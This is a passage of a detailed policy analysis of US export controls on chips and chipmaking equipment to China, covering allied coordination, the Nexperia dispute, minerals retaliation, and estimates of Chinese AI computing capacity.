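Rented access to chips can be revoked, which is an argument for licensing some rentals instead of refusing them all. A data centre in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes if the US government withdraws permission, whereas nobody can recover a processor sold to a buyer in Shenzhen. The customer would keep any model it had already trained, since a model is only a file. Licences therefore make most sense for customers that run services on rented chips, because they need the chips every day and lose the service when access ends.

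## Keeping allies aligned and withstanding retaliation

No American company makes an immersion scanner, and only one of the three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory is American. The United States therefore needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to apply similar controls, or must impose its own rules on their companies. China can retaliate against all of them by withholding ordinary chips and metals.

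### What the allies control

American officials can restrict a type of machine, a named buyer, an end use or the work of an engineer. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that allied governments have mostly used only the first of these powers against Chinese chipmakers. Their export laws grew out of agreements to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and military goods. The broadest of these agreements is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states keep a common list of sensitive goods. Every member, including Russia, must agree to each addition, and adding an item can take up to three years. The founding text also rules out measures aimed at a single country.

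The Dutch and Japanese governments imposed export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023. The Netherlands relied on a clause in EU law that lets a member state add controls for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment. Legal limits therefore only partly explain why allied controls are weaker. The table combines the CSIS comparison with McGuire's testimony.

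| Control | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools for any buyer in China | Licence, usually refused | Licence, judged case by case | Licence, with no presumption of refusal |
| Less advanced tools for advanced fabs | Licence for every American tool | Mostly unrestricted | Mostly unrestricted |
| Named Chinese chipmakers | Entity List | No such list | List covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
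| Servicing at advanced fabs | Barred without a licence | Largely allowed | Largely allowed |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Most toolmakers are on the Entity List | Free unless designed for a controlled tool | Free unless designed for a controlled tool |

The governments are closest on the first row. In September 2024 the Dutch began licensing two older immersion scanners, the 1970i and 1980i, and in April 2025 they added more measuring and testing equipment. Exporters can still sell this equipment if they get a licence. According to Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls*, ASML said the 2024 change only meant applying to The Hague instead of Washington. Domino Theory warned that ASML had a motive to play down the effect, because its market value had fallen by $43 billion in one day that July on news of possible new controls.

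There are conflicting accounts of Dutch policy on servicing chipmaking machines in China. CSIS reports an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines there and supply parts for them. But allied engineers were still working at SMIC and Huawei sites when McGuire testified in November 2025, so any Dutch restriction must have been narrow or loosely applied.

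South Korea and Taiwan can restrict exports to named buyers, but in March 2025 CSIS found no ally that had publicly restricted Chinese chip or AI companies this way. Taiwan did so in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. South Korea has used its industrial-secrets law to stop companies from transferring valuable technology to China. Unlike the Netherlands and Japan, South Korea is not exempt from the December 2024 extension of the foreign direct product rule, though it might gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

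Companies can avoid a control that covers only goods leaving the country by producing abroad. In 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for several chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. A toolmaker with factories in several countries could do the same.

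### Persuading allies or overriding them

A government that accepts the reason for a control has its own motive to enforce it. The best argument for persuasion is the ban on EUV sales to China, which is probably the most effective equipment control. American officials reportedly won Dutch support for the ban in 2019 by showing the country's leaders classified intelligence. A year later, the Dutch defence ministry concluded in an internal memo that further exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to face advanced weapons one day.

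Persuading allies takes time, however. The main American rules came out in October 2022, but the Japanese ones took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from those two countries. Japan and the Netherlands had announced their plans in March, which gave buyers months to stock up, though some of the increase would have happened anyway.

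Applying the foreign direct product rule is faster. ASML and Tokyo Electron rely on sophisticated parts that only American firms make, so Washington has a legal claim over their machines and a practical way to enforce it. McGuire proposes suspending the allies' exemptions until their controls fully match the American ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* recommends both incentives and pressure. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, threatened unilateral action in June 2025 because foreign suppliers were replacing American ones.

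American toolmakers also complain of unfairness, because they have had to give up servicing work at advanced Chinese fabs while their competitors kept it. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, according to ChinaTalk.

The Dutch government calls the extraterritorial parts of the MATCH Act "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that he was focused on stopping the bill, as Zhang reported. Five days later the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies had to agree on controls and should not be forced into them (dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026)).

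ASML's finance chief said a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14% to 15%, or nearly €5 billion a year at the 2025 level. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts service revenue at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so the larger figure must include machines that Chinese customers would no longer buy if ASML could not maintain them. Decrees that China adopted this year also allow it to severely punish foreign companies that break contracts to obey another country's sanctions, so ASML could be penalised there for complying with a US servicing ban.

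Washington's strongest threat, cutting ASML off from American parts, would be hard to carry out because it would also stop deliveries of scanners to TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Micron. ASML would probably comply anyway, since it could not build its machines without those parts, but it would have a reason to design future models without them. European critics point out that Washington has approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China while asking ASML to stop selling older machines there.

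After four years of persuasion, the allies still allow servicing, so there is a good case for a deadline like the 150 days in the MATCH Act. Using the rule against an openly hostile Dutch government would be riskier. BIS can threaten ASML from Washington, but Dutch officials license its exports and are better placed to check what it ships and whom it sends. The United States would do better to offer something in return, such as a share of the cost of Chinese retaliation, and use the rule only if the Dutch refuse.

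### Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all own fabs in China, and until the end of 2025 they had standing permission to equip them with American tools. The US government has replaced this with annual licences. Samsung and SK Hynix have received theirs for 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. TSMC's plant in Nanjing now also needs explicit approval for American tools.

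An annual licence lets BIS decide each year how far a plant can expand or modernise. But chipmakers plan equipment purchases several years ahead, and those unsure of next year's licence have good reason to buy early. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both Korean companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027, even though their access to Western tools is becoming less predictable.

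The policy also conflicts with Washington's efforts to attract investment. SK Hynix is considering a $45 billion plant in New York and wants to fund part of it by increasing production in Dalian, China, where it makes NAND flash, a type of storage memory. The Commerce Department has held back approval for American tools for the Dalian site because they could expand or upgrade it. SK Hynix also faces a year-end deadline for a US tax incentive (Wang, 2026, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*). In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that Washington is heavily burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. Chinese state media have used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

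Refusing tools for SK Hynix's Dalian plant would do little to strengthen the control on AI, because NAND supply does not limit China's output of AI processors. The Commerce Department has a better reason for caution, which is that the tools would stay in China if SK Hynix lost control of the plant, as another foreign chipmaker recently did with its Chinese factory.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips such as the transistors that switch a car's lights and motors. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and was once part of Philips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. Before the dispute over control of the company, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*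 (2026).

In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law, because it feared that mismanagement at Nexperia threatened European supplies. An Amsterdam court then suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia and put nearly all the voting rights in Wingtech's Nexperia shares under independent administration. Wingtech lost the power to run Nexperia but still owns the shares, although news reports often call this a seizure.

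Beijing stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips from China on 4 October. Carmakers ran short of them within weeks. Honda halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut production at its plants in the United States and Canada. The German parts maker Bosch reduced working hours at its Salzgitter plant.

Nexperia's European managers had leverage too. They stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese subsidiary had not paid for them, and the subsidiary declared it would operate independently. Beijing eased its export ban in early November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month, but the court's measures stayed in place.

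The two governments had settled the immediate crisis, but the company remained split. Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) cover later events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | The Amsterdam court orders a formal investigation of Nexperia's management |
| March | Nexperia's Chinese arm says it has begun making its own chips on 12-inch wafers |
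| May | Wingtech sues Nexperia in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of control |
| August | Wingtech announces that the Dongguan court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets |
| Early November | Nexperia seeks $2 billion from Wingtech and others for building a rival supply chain |
| Mid-November | The Amsterdam court orders Wingtech to withdraw its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million |

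Wingtech rejects Nexperia's allegations and damages claim and plans to appeal the latest court order, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

Governments could not have predicted the Nexperia crisis from China's share of mature wafer production, because Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe and Beijing's leverage came from a packaging plant. To find out where they are vulnerable, governments need to trace individual parts through every stage of production, as compute-governance researchers do with AI chips.

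### How long a chip embargo would hurt

A plant that loses some of its supply can draw on its stock until it has switched suppliers, but it has to cut production if the stock runs out first. If an embargo removes a share f of a buyer's supply and switching takes T weeks, the buyer needs a stock of

s = f × T

weeks of normal use to keep working.

| Share of supply lost | Stock needed if switching takes 26 weeks | Stock needed if switching takes 52 weeks |
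|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 70% | 18 weeks | 36 weeks |
| 100% | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |

The 35% is close to China's share of mature capacity, and the 70% is the Dongguan plant's share of Nexperia's shipments. Honda stopped its Mexican plant less than four weeks after the export ban, so its stocks of at least some parts were far below any figure in the table. An average also hides the risk that one missing transistor can stop production of a car that has all its other chips.

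Nexperia's experience suggests that switching suppliers takes six months to a year. Its Chinese arm began looking for substitute wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and had its own chips in production by March. Its European side said in May that deliveries would return to normal gradually over 2026. Moving a custom chip to a new foundry takes nearly a year from design to mass production. Replacing a standard transistor with a competitor's equivalent should be quicker, but carmakers still have to test the replacement.

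Stockpiling chips costs little compared with the damage from a shortage. If a carmaker builds a million cars a year with $50 of vulnerable chips in each, a 36-week stock would cost about $35 million, less than the price of 2,000 cars at $20,000 each. Companies have kept smaller stocks because doing so saves each of them money, and because senior managers rarely give much attention to suppliers of very cheap parts.

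Beijing would also find it hard to keep mature chips from a determined buyer for years, though an embargo could raise their price. Many companies outside China make these chips, and traders in third countries would resell Chinese ones. The same problem weakened Western controls on Russia.

China's direct losses would be modest at first, since SMIC makes about nine-tenths of its sales at home. The larger loss would be future customers. In *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*, Jacobs reports the Chinese side's claim that Nexperia's European managers planned to move 90% of production sourcing outside China by mid-2026 and spend $300 million on a Malaysian plant. Wingtech had a net loss of 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier.

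Mature chips therefore give Beijing strong leverage for a few months and much less after that. A few months can be enough, as when the Dutch government suspended its order within two months of the export ban, long before Nexperia's customers had secured other supplies. The leverage will last longer if cheap Chinese chips drive other suppliers out of business, because buyers will then have fewer alternatives.

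### Tariffs on older chips

The US government has mostly used tariffs to limit this dependence. It doubled its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% at the start of 2025, shortly after the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of China's mature-chip industry. A year later the Trade Representative ruled that Chinese policies unfairly burdened American commerce and set an additional tariff at zero until June 2027, when the rate is due to rise to a level it has yet to announce.

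On 25 November 2026 Washington also announced plans for tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, with a 20% rate for China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The plan covers allies too. Šefčovič objected to the MATCH Act and, in the same remarks, rejected the idea that Europe causes overcapacity, so the tariffs are making it harder to persuade Europeans to accept stricter chip controls.

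The 50% tariff roughly cancels SMIC's recent price cuts. After the cut of early 2025 and the smaller rise that followed, a 28-nanometre wafer costs perhaps $1,650, down from $2,500. The tariff would bring that to $2,475. This comparison ignores packaging and the designer's profit, but the tariff appears to offset the discount without making Chinese chips unusually expensive.

The tariff on chips also applies only to chips imported on their own. The importer of a Vietnamese washing machine with a Chinese chip inside pays whatever tariff applies to washing machines. To apply the chip tariff to such products, customs officials would need to know the origin of every chip inside them, which many manufacturers do not know themselves. Requiring suppliers of cars and weapons to list the origins of their chips would be a better start, because it would also show which parts need a second source.

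Higher prices cannot create new capacity quickly. A zero tariff with a scheduled increase gives buyers time to arrange other suppliers, but only if they believe the increase will happen, and the trade truce gives them some reason to doubt it.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has more durable leverage in metals. It produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also leads in germanium, though its share is not public, and mines 36% of the world's antimony. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in power and radio chips, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. AI processors are mostly silicon, so China's controls on these metals put more pressure on the wider electronics and defence industries than on TSMC's production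 of AI chips.

Beijing began restricting gallium and germanium exports in August 2023 and banned their export to the United States in December 2024, after BIS expanded its controls on equipment and memory. According to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025), the ban caused American shortages, but some companies obtained supplies through third countries, despite China's near-total control of production.

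In April 2025 China also imposed controls on seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts, and it broadened them that October. These controls helped force Washington to back down in the trade war. New refineries take years to build. When China suspended its gallium ban in November 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reported that none of the planned Western projects was likely to reach large-scale production within 12 months.

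China now also has the legal power to apply export controls to named foreign companies and to goods outside its borders. CSIS says most American allies lack these powers.

China's export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony remains suspended until 27 January 2027, though exporters still need licences and it still prohibits sales to the American military. Beijing extended the suspension on 24 November, days after it called the new American rule on rented computing a breach of the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. For now, Beijing seems to value the truce more than immediate retaliation.

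The truce may not protect America's allies. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reported that it was unclear whether Beijing would give Japan similar relief from rare-earth restrictions. An ally that follows the United States on chip controls may therefore still face retaliation after Washington has negotiated its own relief. If the US government wants Japan and the Netherlands to stop servicing Chinese fabs, it should first offer to include them in any minerals deal.

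### The rule traded for rare earths

China's rare-earth restrictions have already led the United States to suspend one of its enforcement tools, the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS published the rule on 30 September 2025, and it was in force for only about six weeks. President Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea a month after the rule was published. The United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for a pause in China's restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

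The suspension began on 10 November 2025 and now runs, like the truce, until 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the text is unchanged and that its requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring advises that exporters must still investigate warning signs about a buyer's ownership, even though majority ownership alone does not currently trigger a licence requirement.

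The suspension matters most for companies like Huawei that work through many subsidiaries, because BIS again has to find and list each one individually. Even if the rule were in force, it would cover only ownership, not control, as National Law Review points out. But to avoid it, such networks would have to give up majority ownership or find outside investors, which would make them harder to run.

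The MATCH Act would put part of the same idea into law by covering affiliates of the chipmakers it names. The president could then no longer suspend that part in return for minerals, so Beijing would have to pressure Congress or the allies whose companies supply the machines.

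## Estimating how well the controls work

All these controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. To judge whether they work, an analyst has to estimate how much computing power those developers have, where it came from and how much they would have had without the controls. The production of China's own AI processors is the easiest part to calculate.

### From wafers to processors

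Output depends on whether logic dies or memory run out first. The number of processors a year that the logic dies allow is

processors = 12 × W × a × g × y / d

W is the number of advanced wafers the fabs process each month, a is the share of them used for AI chips, and g is the number of good dies per wafer. The share of packages that work is y, and each processor has d logic dies.

Suppose Chinese fabs process 20,000 advanced wafers a month and use half of them for Huawei's Ascend 950, which contains two dies of 400 square millimetres. The yield formula used earlier gives the number of good dies, and a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes.

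| Fatal defects per cm² | Good dies per wafer | Ascend 950s a year | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 82 | 3.9 million | 2 million |
| 0.3 | 43 | 2.1 million | 1 million |
| 0.6 | 13 | 620,000 | 320,000 |

Memory limits production more than logic dies do. On Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese-made and smuggled HBM will be enough for only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. The supply of logic dies would be enough for more than six times as many at a defect density of 0.3, and about twice as many at 0.6.

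Huawei puts spare dies into the 950PR, which has slower memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million processors across both versions. That would take about 5,200 wafers a month at 0.3 defects, but 17,100 at 0.6. Huawei is also making older 910Cs, partly from its stock of TSMC dies, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by mid-2026.

It is reasonable to assume that AI chips get half the wafers, because Huawei's phones need many of the rest. If Huawei sells 30 million phones a year with 140-square-millimetre processors, the processors take about 8,500 wafers a month at 0.3 defects per square centimetre and 13,000 at 0.6. At the higher defect rate, phones and Ascends together would need 30,000 wafers a month, and logic would be scarce as well as memory.

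Some analysts do regard logic chips as the main shortage. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Chinese officials help decide which designers get that capacity, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division. Memory could therefore be the limit for Huawei, while its smaller rivals are short of wafers.

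Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could yield "millions of Ascend die per month". They presumably meant millions a year, since a wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size and 20,000 wafers therefore hold only about 1.6 million before any losses.

### Why the capacity figures differ

Estimates of China's advanced capacity range from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 60,000, largely because they measure different things.

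| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei Asia, February 2026 | Under 20,000 | Current output of "relatively advanced" chips in China |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below |
| UBS | 30,000–50,000 in 2025, 50,000–60,000 in 2026 | Several "advanced" fabs, possibly including 22 and 28 nanometres |

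The UBS figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, which describes them as China's total capacity at 22/28 nanometres and below. But the UBS sentence it quotes refers to "capacity expansion", so the figures may be the amounts added each year. That reading fits better with the 150,000 to 160,000 wafers that UBS says China wants by the end of 2027. Adding 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026 would bring China more than halfway there, whereas a total of 60,000 in 2026 would have to more than double in a year.

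Capacity can also exceed output for a long time. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key machines early but could not yet get the accompanying equipment, so the machines might not form production lines in 2026. An estimate based on installed scanners would count this capacity even while it produces no wafers.

SMIC's accounts allow a rough check on estimates of its advanced-wafer output. Phones brought in 14.3% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and computers and tablets 18.3%, according to UDN's *中芯好猛Q3獲利增1.2倍 三項業務爆發推升*. Together they brought in about $1 billion. If SMIC counts AI processors as computer chips and sells advanced wafers for $10,000 each, the price CSIS used, that revenue would equal at most 33,000 advanced wafers a month. The real number should be lower, because SMIC also makes older chips for phones and computers.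 This favours Nikkei's figure as a measure of output, although the ceiling would rise to nearly 48,000 at $7,000 a wafer.

By any of these estimates, advanced chips are a small part of SMIC's business. Its total capacity is 1.116 million wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, or about 496,000 in 12-inch equivalents. The estimate of 20,000 wafers would be 4% of the 12-inch total, and 60,000 would be 12%.

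One of Nikkei's sources described a further 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, on top of the goal of 100,000. At 2,000 wafers a month per scanner, the full 600,000 would take 300 immersion scanners, nearly all the DUV machines that Chinese fabs are thought to have. Unless Chinese-made scanners become good enough for 7-nanometre chips, meeting the 2030 target would leave almost no scanners for 28-nanometre chips.

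### Huawei's output beside Nvidia's

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million. Those chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

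Other forecasts are similar. In December 2025, McGuire forecast a median case and a deliberately generous one in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Hudson Institute cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which measures output in units of Nvidia's B300.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million chips | Just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
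| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 chips | About 0.5% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million chips | 4–5% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | 1–2% of US production |

The Institute for Progress range is equivalent to 155,000 to 400,000 H100s, at about 2.5 H100s per Blackwell processor. That is less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Leaving out the 950PR would reduce Epoch AI's total to about 500,000, so the treatment of slow-memory chips may explain much of the difference.

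Huawei's sales give some reason to think 1.5 million chips is too high. The company expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That would be $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, well below the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed for a 950DT. At an average price of $15,000, the same revenue would cover only 800,000 chips. But the 950PR and 910C probably cost less than the 950DT, and the revenue figure may exclude processors that Huawei installs in its own data centres.

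The comparisons also leave out Chinese designers other than Huawei. Huawei has supplied about 78% of the computing power in Chinese-designed AI chips so far, based on the production totals in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* If that share holds, Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, close to 5% of Nvidia's output.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so they understate Huawei's capacity to generate text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Counting only processors with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Huawei at 1.4% of Nvidia's total memory bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. By arithmetic, the shares are about 0.5% and 1%. Huawei's less mature software has the opposite effect, making its usable capacity lower than the chips' specifications suggest.

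### The computing power China gets elsewhere

Most of the computing power available to Chinese companies comes from foreign-designed chips. ChinaTalk added up every source, using figures that mostly run to the end of 2025, and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
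| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk calculated its range for the total by adding the low ends of its four estimates, then the high ends, which would suit estimates that were all wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a range of roughly 2.2 million to 4 million is more appropriate. Using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling would raise the central figure to about 3 million.

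Some outside evidence supports the total. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese AI models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If these are 16-bit operations, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

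About half of the 2.8 million came from rentals and legal purchases, and about a sixth came from smuggling. Until late 2026, then, better enforcement of the existing rules would have removed less computing power than tightening the rules. For example, a gap in the drafting of the rules let Nvidia legally sell the A800 and H800 for a year. Chinese customers bought about 155,000 H100-equivalents of these chips in that year, a third of all their legal imports.

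Legal imports would look much larger if they were measured by memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts the 1.5 million H20s that China bought as 224,000 H100-equivalents, because the chip is slow at arithmetic. The combined memory bandwidth of those H20s matches that of nearly 1.8 million H100s.

Rented computing is the least certain item. The delay in communicating with distant data centres seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from doing large training runs on a cluster in one place, because the processors exchange data with each other and the customer in China only has to send the program and training data and collect the result. ChinaTalk cites this delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented computing for such runs. The delay would matter if a company tried to train one model across several countries.

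Chinese demand for Nvidia's products remains large. Customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion, about 8% of Nvidia's revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That is two-thirds of what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips all year. In its accounts, Nvidia classifies customers by headquarters, so the total can include equipment for data centres outside China, which the November 2026 rule on remote access now restricts.

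### Whether equipment controls explain the gap

McGuire argues that the gap between the best American AI chips and Huawei's is wide, growing and mainly due to controls on chipmaking equipment. By his figures, the American chips were about five times as powerful in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He attributes this to SMIC being stuck at 7 nanometres. He also points out that Huawei's Ascend 950 is less powerful than the 910C before it, which suggests that Huawei could not get enough large dies without TSMC.

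Comparing the H100 with the 950DT helps to separate the causes. The two have almost the same area of logic silicon, 814 and about 800 square millimetres, but the H100 does twice as much arithmetic. TSMC's process fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre and SMIC's 113 million, so density accounts for a factor of only 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from things like circuit design, clock speed and power consumption. SMIC's older process contributes to the last two, but nobody outside Huawei can say how much.

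Equipment controls also reduce the number of wafers SMIC can process and the share of dies that work. In 2026, however, memory is limiting Huawei's output more than wafers are, so the 2024 controls on HBM explain much of the low total. The ban on TSMC making chips for Huawei matters too. McGuire is right that export controls hold Huawei back, but he gives too much weight to the equipment controls.

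Some of the widening in the gap would have happened without controls, because Nvidia is moving to better processes, larger packages and faster memory regardless of what happens in China. Controls explain why Huawei cannot easily follow, but the ratio of 17 to 1 also reflects Nvidia's own progress.

Chinese officials seem more willing than McGuire expected to accept a chip shortage to help their own chipmakers. He wrote that China's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, but when Washington then approved the more powerful H200, Beijing restricted that as well.

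### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics say the controls gave Chinese firms a protected market. Triolo, who advises companies on China at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls accelerated China's shift to domestic suppliers while reducing American firms' sales, influence and research budgets. He also says that withdrawing American engineers from Chinese fabs left the industry knowing much less about what happens inside them.

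Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the commercial version of this argument to Congress on 1 December 2026. He said restrictions give Huawei a home market in which to improve its products before it expands abroad, and compared this with China's success in 5G mobile networks (IBTimes UK, *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*). Xiang Ligang, a Beijing industry analyst quoted in Global Times, thinks China will keep replacing foreign chips with domestic ones whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If Xiang is right, selling more Nvidia chips will not prevent that, which partly undercuts Huang's argument.

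Demand in China has shifted toward domestic suppliers. A Chinese chip executive told Nikkei Asia that designers used to choose TSMC or Samsung by default but have now all turned to domestic manufacturers. Huawei had 23% of China's AI chip market in 2024, against Nvidia's 66%, and its AI chip revenue is expected to grow 60% this year. Cambricon made its first annual profit in 2025. These companies gained customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia, partly because of US and Chinese government policy.

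Huang's comparison with 5G fits less well. Huawei could make enough 5G equipment to sell it worldwide, but Chinese fabs can barely keep up with domestic orders for its AI processors. Huawei could become a serious exporter of them later if memory and yields improve.

### What SMIC's results show

SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, and used 97.3% of its capacity, according to The Standard. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, says American sanctions have given the company a captive AI market.

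Most of the growth came from other products. According to UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元*, Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, finds that the main sources were power-management and other supporting chips for AI systems, along with industrial and car chips. Zhao gives a similar account, naming power chips, speciality memory and controllers as the AI-related products. American rules don't control most chips of these kinds, so their sales are weak evidence about how controls affect AI processors.

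Tung also points out that SMIC's share of world foundry revenue has barely moved, from 5.3% in 2022 to 5.4% in the second quarter of 2026. But TSMC has grown so much that this share hides SMIC's gains, mostly in older chips, against its real competitors. SMIC's share of the market outside TSMC rose from about 16% in 2024 to 20% in 2026, based on Counterpoint's figure for TSMC in 2024 and TrendForce's for the rest.

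Chinese buyers may be choosing SMIC for those chips partly because they fear future American restrictions, which would support Triolo's argument. Low prices and pressure from Beijing could equally explain the choice, and the accounts are not enough to separate these motives.

### State support before 2022

If controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, state support should have risen faster after October 2022. Tung's figures for SMIC's subsidies provide a test.

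| Year | Subsidies SMIC recorded as income | Average growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $157 million | |
| 2022 | $289 million | 16–17% a year |
| 2025 | $473 million | about 18% a year |

The growth rate hardly changed. From 2018 to 2025, the subsidies equalled 49% of SMIC's operating profit, and without them the company would have made an operating loss in four of those eight years. Beijing was subsidizing a national foundry long before Washington restricted AI chips.

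This test has two weaknesses. Subsidies are a small part of the support SMIC receives, since outside shareholders in its subsidiaries, including state funds, put in $1.92 billion in 2025 alone. The United States was also putting pressure on Chinese technology companies before October 2022, adding Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so the earlier growth may partly be a response to that pressure.

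China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from an annual rate of about $17 billion in mid-2022, before the main controls existed, to more than twice that in 2024. Much of the increase was stockpiling, which the controls encouraged. Some of the equipment went to Huawei's new network of fabs, which a phone and telecom equipment company probably would not have equipped if TSMC had still been making its chips.

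The rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market since 2021 is better evidence for Triolo's view than purchases of foreign machines, which do not make China self-sufficient. CSIS also concludes that the controls made China's effort more unified and urgent, even while limiting its access to the most advanced technology. The controls probably sped up an existing programme, most clearly in equipment.

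### What China would have without the controls

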